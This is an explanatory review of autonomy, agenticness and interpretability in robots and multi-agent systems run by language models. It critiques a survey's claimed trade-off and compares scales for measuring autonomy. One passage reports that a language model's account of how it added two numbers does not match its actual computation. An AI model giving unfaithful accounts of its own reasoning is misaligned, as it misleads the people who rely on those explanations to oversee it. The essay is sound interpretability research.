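# Autonomy and interpretability in robots and multi-agent systems run by language models

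## What do autonomy, agenticness and interpretability mean for a robot run by a language model?

A robot run by a language model is one whose actions depend at least partly on the kind of neural network that powers chatbots. The network may plan the robot's steps, control its arms directly, or exchange messages with other networks that each handle part of the job. These systems have grown quickly since the early ones of 2022. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind models that walk a humanoid robot across a room, tie knots with a five-fingered hand, and plan tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents a successor that followed in November 2026 as the company's most capable model yet for turning sight and language into movement.

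The more work people hand over to a robot, the more they may want to know why it did what it did. In their review of 30 systems, *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications*, Raptis, Kapoutsis and Kosmatopoulos (2025) see a trade-off between autonomy and interpretability. Readers need to know what these terms mean to judge that claim, but much of the literature uses them loosely.

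### Language models, agents and multi-agent systems

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it estimates how likely each possible next piece (a "token") is. The probability of a whole text is the product p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × p(w₂ | w₀, w₁), and so on to the last token. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. A large language model learns its probabilities by training on enormous amounts of text, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights. Engineers choose the training procedure but don't write the rules that come out of it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". As a result, nobody can simply look up the reason for an output.

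In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as software that combines a language model with ways to perceive an environment, a memory, tools, and a loop in which the results of one action inform the choice of the next. The definition in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes independence, since an agent pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) require only that the software operates in an environment and takes actions within it. This looser definition is more useful for robots because it includes agents that ask permission before every move.

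In a multi-agent system, several agents interact and may adapt to each other's behaviour and goals. They can cooperate or compete. The agents may be in different robots, or they may be several language models that divide the control of a single robot arm.

### One request, three designs

Suppose a person says to a robot, "bring me a bottle of water".

The oldest of the three designs is the planner-and-skills system, in which a language model chooses the steps and separate controllers carry them out. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presents the standard example, SayCan, a system with 551 skills for a kitchen robot, each with a short label such as "pick up the can". At every step, the language model scores each label by how well it continues the request. A second network, the value function, estimates from the current scene how likely each skill is to succeed.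 The system multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product.

A hypothetical example shows why SayCan needs both the language model's score and the value function's. Suppose the language model gives 0.5 to "pick up the bottle of water" and 0.4 to "find a bottle of water". No bottle is in view, so the value function gives picking one up a 0.1 chance of success and finding one a 0.9 chance. SayCan multiplies the two scores for each step, getting 0.05 and 0.36, so the robot looks for a bottle. SayCan then adds the chosen step to the text and scores all the labels again, repeating this until the winning label is "done".

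A person can read the steps, their order, the rejected options and the two numbers behind each choice. The chosen label also affects what the robot does, since the controller takes it as an input. But the plan doesn't show why the language model scored one option 0.5 and another 0.4, or how the controller, itself a trained network, turns a camera image into a reach and a grip. The plan would also read the same if the robot knocked the bottle over. Ahn and colleagues call the result a "fully explainable sequence of steps", which is a fair description of the sequence but overstates how well a person can explain the networks that choose the steps and carry them out.

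A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The term dates from *RT-2* (2023), which treated robot actions as text for the model to produce. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) represents the model as a function π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ contains the images, the instruction and usually the robot's readings of its own body, and Aₜ is a short run, or "chunk", of upcoming actions. Chunks help because these models run only a few times a second, but a robot needs commands tens of times a second to move smoothly.

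When a plain VLA is asked for the water, a person can read the request and the motor commands, but there may be no step between them that corresponds to "find" or "pick up". *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, goes further and holds that a VLA's competence "cannot be edited, audited, or recombined after training". That is a strong claim, given that a research field is devoted to reading and altering the insides of neural networks.

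Not every VLA is this closed. Kadam and Parsa distinguish the single network from two other arrangements. In a dual system, a slow vision-language model passes vectors (lists of numbers with no agreed meaning for a reader) to a fast action module. In a hierarchy, a high-level model passes on something a person can inspect, such as a written subtask or a path drawn on the image. A single network can also write a reasoning trace, which is text about the scene and its next step, before it acts. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) includes a trace from a robot packing a bag. It gives the next step as "pick up the purple water bottle from the table with your right hand" and describes the motion, such as which arm moves and which way the wrist turns. The team argues that such traces let people inspect the planned actions and predict what comes next. But the model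 computes the movement from the camera images as well as the trace, so a reader cannot tell from the trace alone whether it affected the movement.

The third design is a team of agents that communicate with each other. Raptis and colleagues describe MALMM, a system with three language-model agents: a planner, a coder and a supervisor that oversees execution and catches errors. For the bottle of water, the planner might write a plan to open the fridge, take the bottle and close the door. The coder turns this plan into a program for the arm. If the gripper closes without grasping the bottle, the supervisor detects the error and has the other agents try again. A team can also include several robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a planning model that leaves movement to a VLA, lets robots communicate and divide a shared task according to their physical strengths.

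If the agents write in ordinary language and someone keeps the messages, a person can read the entire conversation. This may be the longest readable record of the three designs. But the messages don't show how each agent computed its reply, and a message may not have affected the agent that received it. The coder, for example, might have written the same program whatever the planner told it. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a small mistake early in a chain of reasoning can cascade through the tasks that depend on it. If the planner names the wrong cupboard for the bottle, the robot can search the wrong shelf even though the program and the supervisor's corrections each look sensible.

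### Autonomy, capability and agenticness

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Capability is how well it performs tasks. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set autonomy independently of capability. In their examples, a capable agent has little autonomy because it must consult its user before each action, while a simple agent with only a calculator runs unsupervised in the background all day. Similarly, the water robot can be set to ask before it opens the fridge or to open it without asking, and its network, arm and success rate could be the same in both settings.

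Feng and colleagues allow a "user" to be another AI agent, so they count a robot that waits for approval from a supervising language model as less autonomous than one that does not wait. The definition used here refers to a person, so approval from another machine does not change a robot's autonomy. The difference matters for teams, where agents may check each other constantly with no human involved.

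Autonomy and capability tend to rise together because people give more freedom to machines that work, so it is easy to blame one for the effects of the other. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and expect that it may widen as models grow. This concern is about capability, so it would apply even to a very large model that needed permission for every centimetre of movement. Anyone who compares a small, closely supervised scripted robot with a robot that runs a large VLA and moves freely is changing both autonomy and capability, and can't tell which made the second robot harder to understand.

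Agenticness is the degree to which a system has the properties of an agent. Raptis and colleagues list these properties as autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, adaptability and decision-making, so agenticness is broader than autonomy. A robot that learned to handle unfamiliar bottle caps would become more adaptable, and therefore more agentic, even if people supervised it as closely as before.

### Interpretability, explanation, faithfulness and auditability

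Interpretability is the degree to which a person can find out what produced a system's decision. An explanation is an account of the decision given to someone, and it may or may not accurately describe how the system made it. Some designs make the account part of the decision process. SayCan, for example, chooses an action by multiplying two numbers that people can see. Others produce the account afterwards, for a system whose workings people can't inspect. Researchers call these explanations post hoc.

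An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation, because the judge has no cue to doubt it.

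*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model works along parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92, another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That is not how it reached the answer. *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, a ByteByteGo newsletter article, attributes the mismatch to training, because the model learned to explain sums from text that people had written and learned to do them separately. A robot that says "I took the left bottle because it was closer" could be wrong about itself in the same way, and its owner would have no way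 to see the computation behind the choice.

Auditability is another distinct property, which Raptis and colleagues define as the capability to log, trace and externally review a robot's decisions and actions after the fact. A complete log of camera images, messages and joint angles lets an investigator establish that the robot dropped the bottle at 10:42 and what it had written just before, but it may not show why the robot dropped it. A robot could also display a faithful explanation on a screen and save nothing, so an investigator who arrived the next day would find no record of it.

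### Three possible sources of conflict

If autonomy and interpretability do work against each other, at least three things could be the cause. Each is a hypothesis that experiments could support or refute.

Readable formats may limit what a robot can express. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models: Experimental Insights from a Real-World UR5 Platform* (2026), older robots with separate modules for seeing, planning and moving are easier to interpret but typically handle only predefined tasks. The format could be part of the reason. Kadam and Parsa write a hierarchical VLA as two functions, one that turns images and the instruction into an intermediate zₜ, and one that turns zₜ, the current images and the body readings into movement. The second function never receives the instruction. If a person says "bring me the bottle, but the cap is loose" and zₜ is "pick up the bottle", the warning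 doesn't reach the second function. A vector might have carried it, along with details of force and angle that are hard to put into words. But a more detailed sentence might have carried the warning too, so the loss could come from a poor choice of words more than from the use of words.

Writing a trace also takes time, because a language model produces text one token after another. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a trace of 40 tokens takes 0.8 seconds. A robot that needs 20 commands a second needs 16 in that time. Someone waiting for water will hardly notice the delay, but a tipping bottle could fall before the robot reacts. Engineers can try to hide the delay. Google DeepMind, for example, describes its planner as able to think about the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

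Both of these would reduce the robot's capability, and people might then allow it less freedom. Neither would reduce its autonomy in the strict sense, because a slow or clumsy robot can still work alone all day.

The third candidate, human attention, directly affects autonomy. A person who approves each action before it happens is "in the loop", and every such approval makes the robot less autonomous by definition. If the robot makes hundreds of decisions in a few minutes, nobody could read a paragraph about each one, and a person who tried might soon start to approve them without reading. Researchers call this tendency to rely on a machine without enough scrutiny "automation bias". Reading about only a sample of the steps, or only those the robot flags as doubtful, would take less attention and leave the robot more freedom, but the person might miss a step that mattered.

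## Where does the claim of a trade-off come from, and how good is the evidence?

Raptis and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off on a chart that plots 30 robotic systems by how agentic they are and by how well they handle ethics, safety and transparency. Almost none of the systems score high on both. Whether this shows that autonomy makes robots harder to understand depends on what the scores measure, which readers can check in the tables behind the chart.

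### How the review rated 30 systems

Raptis and colleagues searched databases such as Scopus and IEEE Xplore for papers from 2022 to 2025. They included only papers about systems that ran on a physical robot, involved a language model in decisions or control, and showed at least one of the four characteristics that make up agenticness, such as autonomy or adaptability. The review covers nothing after June 2025, when the journal accepted it.

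A few of the 30 fit these criteria poorly. RONAR uses a language model to describe what a robot is doing, but the model doesn't control the robot. The table lists RT-1, a network trained on more than 130,000 demonstrations, as having "no LLM loop".

The authors rated every system Low, Moderate or High on each of the four characteristics and treated the average as its overall agenticness. A robot that works for long periods without help and sets its own sub-goals would get High for autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. One that only follows preset waypoints under an operator's constant watch would get Low for autonomy. SayCan, the kitchen robot with a fixed list of skills, gets Moderate for adaptability because it can't go beyond that list, and High for the other three characteristics.

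A second set of ratings covers fairness (whether the robot treats different groups of people equally), safety guardrails, transparency and auditability. For these, the paper sorts the systems into five clusters and gives each cluster one rating per metric. The table below turns all these ratings into numbers, with Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

| Cluster | Systems | Transparency rating | Average of the four ethics and safety metrics | Average agenticness | Systems with High autonomy |
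|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical rigour and safety | 4 | Moderate | 2.50 | 2.56 | 3 |
| Governance and compliance | 4 | Moderate | 2.50 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Transparency and interpretability | 5 | High | 2.25 | 2.55 | 3 |
| Robust safety and technical alignment | 6 | Moderate | 2.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Capability first, few ethical measures | 11 | Low | 1.00 | 2.59 | 8 |

The transparency cluster includes ProgPrompt, whose language model writes its plan as a short program, and LLM-MARS, which lays out a robot team's tasks as a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions. The capability cluster contains large neural networks such as PaLM-E and Gato, but also LLM-GROP, in which a language model writes a list of symbolic steps for a conventional motion planner.

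Raptis and colleagues' chart puts agenticness on the horizontal axis and the average of the ethics and safety metrics on the vertical axis. They name five systems as closest to combining high scores on both. RoCo, MALMM and LLM2Swarm coordinate several robots or several language models. LaMI responds to people's speech and gestures. Manipulate-Anything controls a robot arm, checks whether each step worked, and retries any that failed.

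The paper gives two reasons for the gap. Highly agentic systems tend to depend on huge language models whose workings people can't follow, and systems that stress interpretability, such as those that plan in code, often confine the robot to "structured, semi-automatic behaviors". Most designs avoid both extremes by letting a language model plan and leaving movement to conventional software, which is safer but restricts what the language model can do. The paper calls the result "a fundamental trade-off in current LLM-robotics architectures", but it treats the gap as an open problem that engineers might solve, for example by having an explainable "guardian" system monitor a more agentic one.

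### Transparency is only a quarter of the vertical axis

The vertical axis shows an average of four metrics, and only one of them is transparency, even though a reader would expect an axis labelled from "Opaque Black Box" to "Full Glass-Box Explainability" to show how well people can understand each robot.

A warehouse robot that fully and faithfully explains every decision, but has no bias tests, weak safety checks and no logs, might score 3 for transparency and 1 for each of the other metrics, an average of 1.5. A second robot with excellent bias tests, safety checks and logs would score 1 for transparency and 3 for the rest, an average of 2.5, if nobody could tell why it does anything. The chart would place the second robot well above the first, even though it is much harder to understand.

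The real ratings show a milder version of this. The transparency cluster averages 2.25, less than the 2.50 of two clusters with only Moderate transparency. All five systems that the paper names as closest to the corner come from those two clusters, so none has a High rating for transparency.

Inner Monologue is rated High for transparency and for all four agentic characteristics. Its language model plans in words and receives written feedback as the robot works, such as whether the last action succeeded. If a cup falls over, the feedback is added to the text and the model changes the plan. On a chart of agenticness against transparency alone, Inner Monologue would be high on both, a combination that should not occur if the claimed trade-off holds.

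Counting fairness also distorts the vertical axis. Raptis and colleagues acknowledge that picking up objects and finding a route don't usually involve decisions about different groups of people. A robot that stacks blocks can therefore look less explainable because it loses points for lacking a bias test it has little use for.

Among these 30 systems, the less transparent ones do not tend to be more autonomous, as they would if there were a trade-off. Autonomy is High in 8 of the 11 systems with Low transparency, 11 of the 14 with Moderate transparency and 3 of the 5 with High transparency. Average agenticness in the three groups is 2.59, 2.77 and 2.55. Without RONAR, which only narrates, the High-transparency average rises to 2.75, above the Low-transparency average.

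These differences are too small, and the ratings too coarse, to disprove a trade-off. The sample would probably not have revealed one even if it existed, because 22 of the 30 systems have High autonomy, leaving only eight others for comparison.

### The ratings and the text disagree

Raptis and colleagues acknowledge that the agenticness ratings are their own interpretations and that quantitative measures would be better. For the ethics and safety metrics, they inferred a rating from a system's design when its paper didn't discuss the subject. They also rated one of their own systems, RobotIQ, and placed it in the transparency cluster.

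Some ratings seem to measure the wrong thing. RobotGPT uses ChatGPT to produce example programs, then trains a separate network on them to control the robot. The authors rate it only Moderate for autonomy, partly because the network stays fixed while the robot works. But a fixed network can control a robot all day without anyone's approval. It lacks adaptability, and the authors mark it down for that separately.

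Code as Policies is a more serious case. Its language model writes a program that controls the robot, and the review's text praises this for its "transparency and verifiability", because a person can inspect or simulate the code before the robot runs it. But the table puts Code as Policies in the capability cluster, with Low transparency. ProgPrompt also writes its plans as programs and has the same four agenticness ratings, yet it gets High transparency. Both also get High autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that planning in code makes a robot semi-automatic.

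The text is also inconsistent about teams of robots. One passage says that multi-agent systems lead on ethics and accountability, and that their transparency is "inherently higher" because the agents communicate in ordinary language or behaviour trees. The discussion of the chart says that they "fall significantly short in transparency and ethical safeguards", yet four of the five systems that the authors place closest to the ideal corner are multi-agent systems. The same discussion says that navigation systems stay near the centre of the chart, although an earlier comparison found that they scored lowest on all the ethics and safety metrics.

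Part of the confusion may come from treating oversight and transparency as the same thing. The authors write that "insisting on transparency and strict oversight tends to limit the system's autonomy". Strict oversight does limit autonomy if a person has to approve the robot's actions. But a robot can display its plan and carry it out without waiting for approval.

### An empty corner may only show what people have tried

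Even if the chart were reliable, its corner might be empty either because nobody can build a robot that is both highly autonomous and easy to understand, or because few people had tried by 2025. The review gives some reason to suspect that few had tried. Its largest cluster consists of 11 projects that focused on capability and mostly left ethics and transparency for later, and it describes many systems in the field as proofs of concept. The review also notes that transparency measures depend more on the task than on any standard practice, as one would expect if teams added them only where they saw a need.

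The review's selection criteria called for systems with a language model in the loop, so almost every robot in the sample contains a large network that people can't fully explain. The review therefore can't show how these robots compare with autonomous robots that use only conventional planning software, which might be easier to follow.

A similar gap exists in machine learning more broadly. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Some organisations want to keep their models secret, and some people assume that an interpretable model would be less accurate. Robot builders who share this assumption would not build systems that are both highly autonomous and interpretable, whether or not the assumption is true.

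Researchers could test for a trade-off by building two versions of the same robot, one interpretable and one not, giving both the same autonomy, and comparing how they perform. A survey of finished systems can't make this comparison, because the systems also differ in their tasks, hardware, models and aims.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

People have disputed for years whether interpretable models are less accurate, mostly for predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend or which treatment suits a patient. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats the loss of accuracy as real. It discusses linear models, which multiply each input by a number and add up the results. For these models, interpretability often means sparsity, where most of the numbers are zero, so a person has only a few inputs to consider. For example, a buyer could check in a minute a model that predicts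 house prices from only three of fifty facts about a house, but the model would lose any accuracy the other 47 could have added.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for important decisions people should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, finds "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability" across the whole process of working with data. It also holds that interpretability often improves accuracy. For example, a person who can read a model might notice an error in the data and correct it.

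These positions are closer than they seem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that requiring a model to be sparse almost always reduces its accuracy, especially if the model must be extremely small. It objects only to treating readability and small size as the same thing.

The distinction is useful when assessing robots' plans. The plan "pick up the bottle" omits the warning about the loose cap because the plan is short, so the omission is not an argument against writing plans in words.

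But predicting reoffending is only partly comparable to controlling a robot. A person can write out a formula for the risk of reoffending on a card, whereas a robot arm has to turn a stream of camera images into movement many times a second, and it is much less clear that an interpretable model could match a neural network at that. The dispute is also about accuracy, which is a form of capability, so settling it wouldn't show whether an interpretable robot needs more supervision.

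### A similar gap in teams of software agents

Händler (2023), in *A Taxonomy for Autonomous LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Architectures*, rated seven systems on autonomy and "alignment", which here means how much users can adjust a system's behaviour. In these systems, which include Auto-GPT and MetaGPT, language-model agents work through a goal on a computer. Händler also found a combination of extreme ratings that none of the systems had.

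The autonomy and alignment scales each have three levels. At the lowest level of autonomy, agents follow rules the designers fixed in advance. At the middle level they can adapt within a given structure, and at the highest they organise their own work. At the lowest level of alignment, the designers build in all the controls and users can't change them. At the middle level users can set preferences before the system starts, and at the highest they can steer it while it runs.

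Händler applied both scales to 12 aspects of each system, such as how it breaks down a goal and how its agents communicate. None of the resulting 84 pairs of ratings includes the highest level of alignment.

Händler remarks that high autonomy mostly goes with low alignment. Of the 27 pairs with the highest autonomy, 23 (85%) have the lowest alignment, but so do 49 of the other 57 (86%). Users had little control over these systems however autonomous they were, so the ratings are no evidence that autonomy caused the low alignment.

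Händler doesn't claim that it was. Händler treats alignment as a complement to autonomy and recommends that developers build systems that respond to users while they run. So Händler saw a gap much like the one in the robot chart and treated it as work to be done. The two gaps differ, though, because being able to steer a system is different from understanding it. Händler also defines autonomy as independence from fixed rules, which an agent could have even if a person approved each of its actions.

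### One task, two designs

In *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures*, Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues (2025) argue that there is a trade-off between a robot's ability to handle the many ways people speak and its verifiability. Their study comes closer to a comparison that could reveal such a trade-off because they tested two designs on the same task, which was to turn a request such as "put the mug left of the banana" into a structured command for a robot.

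In the translator design, a language model rewrites the request in simple English, and a conventional parser, which follows a written grammar, then works out the command. In the direct design, the language model produces the command itself. The team counts the translator design as more interpretable because people can read the grammar and the rules for applying it. The team stipulated this and didn't measure how well anyone understood either design.

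The researchers started with 300 simple sentences and used GPT-4 to create variations with polite hints, slang, hesitations and mid-sentence corrections. They also added speech-recognition errors. They trained small Llama 2 models on more than 22,000 examples and tested them on about 2,000 new ones. They expected the translator design to do about as well as the direct one, or better.

The translator design did much worse. With the best model, it named the right action in 73% of cases, compared with 98% for the direct design, and linked the objects correctly to the action in 70%, compared with 94%. Both designs did poorly on actions missing from the training data. The direct design named at most 23% of these correctly, and the translator design named none.

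Most of the gap on familiar actions seems to come from sentences that the grammar couldn't handle. The parser accepted only 74% of the rewritten requests, and the translator design also got the speaker's intent right in 74% of cases. These failures are at least easy to detect, because the parser rejects the sentence and the robot can ask the person to rephrase it. A language model that misreads a request may instead produce a valid command for the wrong action.

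The written grammar therefore reduced the robot's capability in this experiment, but not its autonomy, since neither design determines whether a person has to approve the robot's movements. With the direct design, people can still read the commands, which list the intent, the action and the objects, and Sarathy and colleagues describe this output as interpretable. But people no longer have a set of rules that they can follow from the request to the command.

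The size of the loss may also depend on the models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a stronger model might be better at rewriting requests into sentences that the grammar accepts. Sarathy and colleagues saw no reason to expect that larger models would change the result, but they didn't test any with more than 7 billion weights.

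## How is agenticness measured?

Raptis and colleagues rated the agenticness of 30 robots from published descriptions and said that quantitative measures would be better. Other researchers have proposed several, although many still depend on someone's judgement. Some grade a system on a list of properties, some depend only on what the person does while the system runs, and some are calculated from test results or logs of everyday use. The choice of measure affects the supposed trade-off, because the same robot can be highly agentic on one measure and have almost no autonomy on another.

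### Grading a list of properties

Much of the current vocabulary dates from 2023, when Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, defined agenticness as the extent to which a system can reach difficult goals in complicated settings, adapting as it goes and needing little direct supervision. They divide it into four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A program that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions by subject.
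- Environmental complexity is how varied the settings are in which the system succeeds. A program that plays every board game well has more of it than one that only plays chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system reacts to the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than an automated system with fixed rules.
- Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention or supervision, as a car does when it drives itself under certain conditions.

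The last component, independent execution, is hard to interpret because its definition includes the word "reliably". A robot could score low because its owner insists on approving its actions or because it often drops things, and the score wouldn't distinguish between these cases. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from how well a system performs a task, but independent execution mixes the two. They also don't tie agenticness to having a body, and they consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots.

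In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) first sets a minimum standard, under which an agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of its surroundings. Systems that meet this standard then get one of three levels on each of five dimensions. The table gives Bent's examples.

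| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A factory arm picks up known parts from fixed places | A delivery robot finds its way around obstacles | A household robot cooks, choosing and combining utensils |
| Goal-directed behaviour | A stock system rearranges part of a warehouse for urgent orders | A project assistant weighs a deadline against staff workload | A teaching system sets and revises learning goals for a student |
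| Temporal coherence | A smart home remembers recent temperature preferences | A personal assistant keeps track of tasks across conversations | A research system connects a new result with an approach that failed months ago |
| Learning and adaptation | A document sorter improves in periodic training sessions | An inspection system adjusts to new products while it runs | A traffic system applies one district's strategies to another |
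| Autonomy | A trading program falls back on preset rules when its data look wrong | An inspection drone changes its method when a sensor fails | A factory controller devises new workflows after an unprecedented set of breakdowns |

Bent defines autonomy as operating without constant outside guidance, but the examples of autonomy all concern coping with errors. A system reaches a higher level by recovering better from trouble, whether or not it needs permission to act. Bent therefore gives the same autonomy rating, Intermediate, to an office assistant that needs its user's confirmation for significant decisions and to a robot vacuum cleaner, which cleans without asking anyone.

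The scale also seems to have no level low enough for the vacuum cleaner's learning. Bent writes that the robot can't improve through experience, but even the lowest level, Threshold, requires some improvement.

Other lists leave out learning. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses four properties: a system can reach a goal without precise instructions, affect the world with little human mediation, act as if it pursues an objective, and make and carry out plans. A robot that learned to open unfamiliar bottle caps would become more agentic according to Bent or Shavit and colleagues, but not necessarily according to this list.

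### Scales based on human control

Numbered levels of automation are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. Engineers couldn't yet build an intelligent robot that worked alone on the seabed, so the practical question was how much of the job to give to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation has ten levels.

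Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the idea of levels of automation. At level 1 of their scale a person does everything without help, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of options. The paper also separated the choice of which functions to automate from how far to automate each one. A robot could therefore be highly automated in moving its arm and barely automated in deciding what to pick up.

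Early researchers chose such levels themselves, as settings in experiments. For example, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) varied how much of a control task the computer handled, to see whether intermediate levels would keep operators involved and aware of what was happening.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the levels the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles into a scale from A.0 to A.5. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal (the person or system in charge) dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task, and at A.2 a range of tasks. At A.3 it automates most tasks but still needs input on critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it performs all tasks without oversight.

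The scale combines the number of tasks a system can do with how closely someone supervises it. A robot that only vacuums, but does so all day unsupervised, might be rated A.1 because it automates one task, or A.5 because it does everything it was built for without oversight.

Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their five levels only by the user's role. The table applies them to a robot that fetches a bottle of water.

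| Level | User's role | What happens when someone wants water |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The person makes the plan. The robot moves on command, or suggests a move and waits for approval. |
| L2 | Collaborator | They plan together and divide the work. The person can edit the plan or take control at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The robot plans and acts, but asks for advice, such as which bottle the person prefers. |
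| L4 | Approver | The robot contacts the person only when it can't continue alone, for example because the cupboard is locked or the next action needs permission. |
| L5 | Observer | The robot handles everything. The person can read its log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Different scales can use the same word for different roles. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for a user who advises a fairly independent agent, while a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues uses it for an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it.

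Even people who adopt Feng and colleagues' levels change them. In the original L5, the user can't give input or change what the agent does, except by switching it off. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses the same label for an agent whose human supervisor "monitors and can intervene". Two robots rated L5 might therefore differ in whether anyone can correct them during a job.

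Safin and Balta add a separate five-level scale for agency, meaning what a system can perceive and affect. It runs from a model that only works on the text it receives to one that makes changes that are hard to undo, such as submitting an official filing. They argue that, in practice, designers can't choose the levels of autonomy and agency independently. People have fewer chances to catch a more autonomous system's errors, so the system is reliable only if its possible actions stay within what it can handle alone. The argument is plausible, but their diagram of the relationship isn't fitted to data.

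Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate a system's effects separately, giving more weight to physical ones. On their "efficacy" scale, a system with limited powers in the physical world gets E.3, the same as one with almost complete control of a simulated world. They reason that a simulation can often be reset, but physical damage may be permanent.

### Formulas for particular tasks

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) collected dozens of metrics and benchmarks and sorted them into Bent's five dimensions. Most of these measures use test results, so they depend less on a rater's impression.

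For navigation, the usual measure is success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of trials. Sᵢ is 1 if the robot reached its goal in trial i and 0 if it didn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the distance the robot actually travelled. Suppose a robot makes three trips to a kitchen 6 metres away. It travels 6 metres on the first trip and 8 on the second, and gets lost on the third. Its scores are 1, 0.75 and 0, so its SPL is about 0.58.

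This measures how well the robot gets around, but not how independently it does so. The robot could score a perfect 1 even if a person steered it with a joystick.

Loop rate is meant to detect a system that repeats itself without getting anywhere:

Loop rate = 1 − (number of different actions or states) / (total number of steps)

A robot that takes 20 steps and visits 15 different places has a loop rate of 0.25. The formula doesn't account for progress, so a robot that mops the hall twice because it was still dirty can get the same score as one stuck circling a chair leg.

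Interventions per step, which Lassiter and Bent list under safety, is the measure closest to autonomy in the sense of acting without a person's approval. It is the number of times a supervisor approves, undoes or corrects an action, divided by the number of steps. A robot that needs approval for each of 40 steps scores 1. A score of 0 could mean either that the robot needed no help or that nobody was watching.

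Lassiter and Bent's sorting of metrics into dimensions is also imperfect, because some metrics appear under two dimensions. An index of how well an agent chooses its tools appears under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. A measure of the computing resources used per completed task appears under both learning and goal-directed behaviour. Combining all the metrics into a score for each dimension would therefore count the same results twice.

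Lassiter and Bent found no published method for tracking spatial errors across agents, such as confusing the robot's own left with a direction on the map. They also call for benchmarks of memory and state awareness, which are central to temporal coherence.

### Logs of everyday use

Another approach is to observe how much freedom people actually give their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 actions taken through the interface that other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models.

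One measure was how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. Half of these runs lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that a rapid influx of users and a return from holiday projects to narrower work tasks may explain the decline.

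The longest runs grew steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that users may also have come to trust the agent and given it more ambitious tasks. But the company acknowledges that run length by itself is a poor measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time and would therefore look less autonomous.

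Approvals give more information about supervision. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users.

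These results are compatible, because someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Counting only approvals would miss this supervision, and new users would look more trusting than they were if only interruptions were counted.

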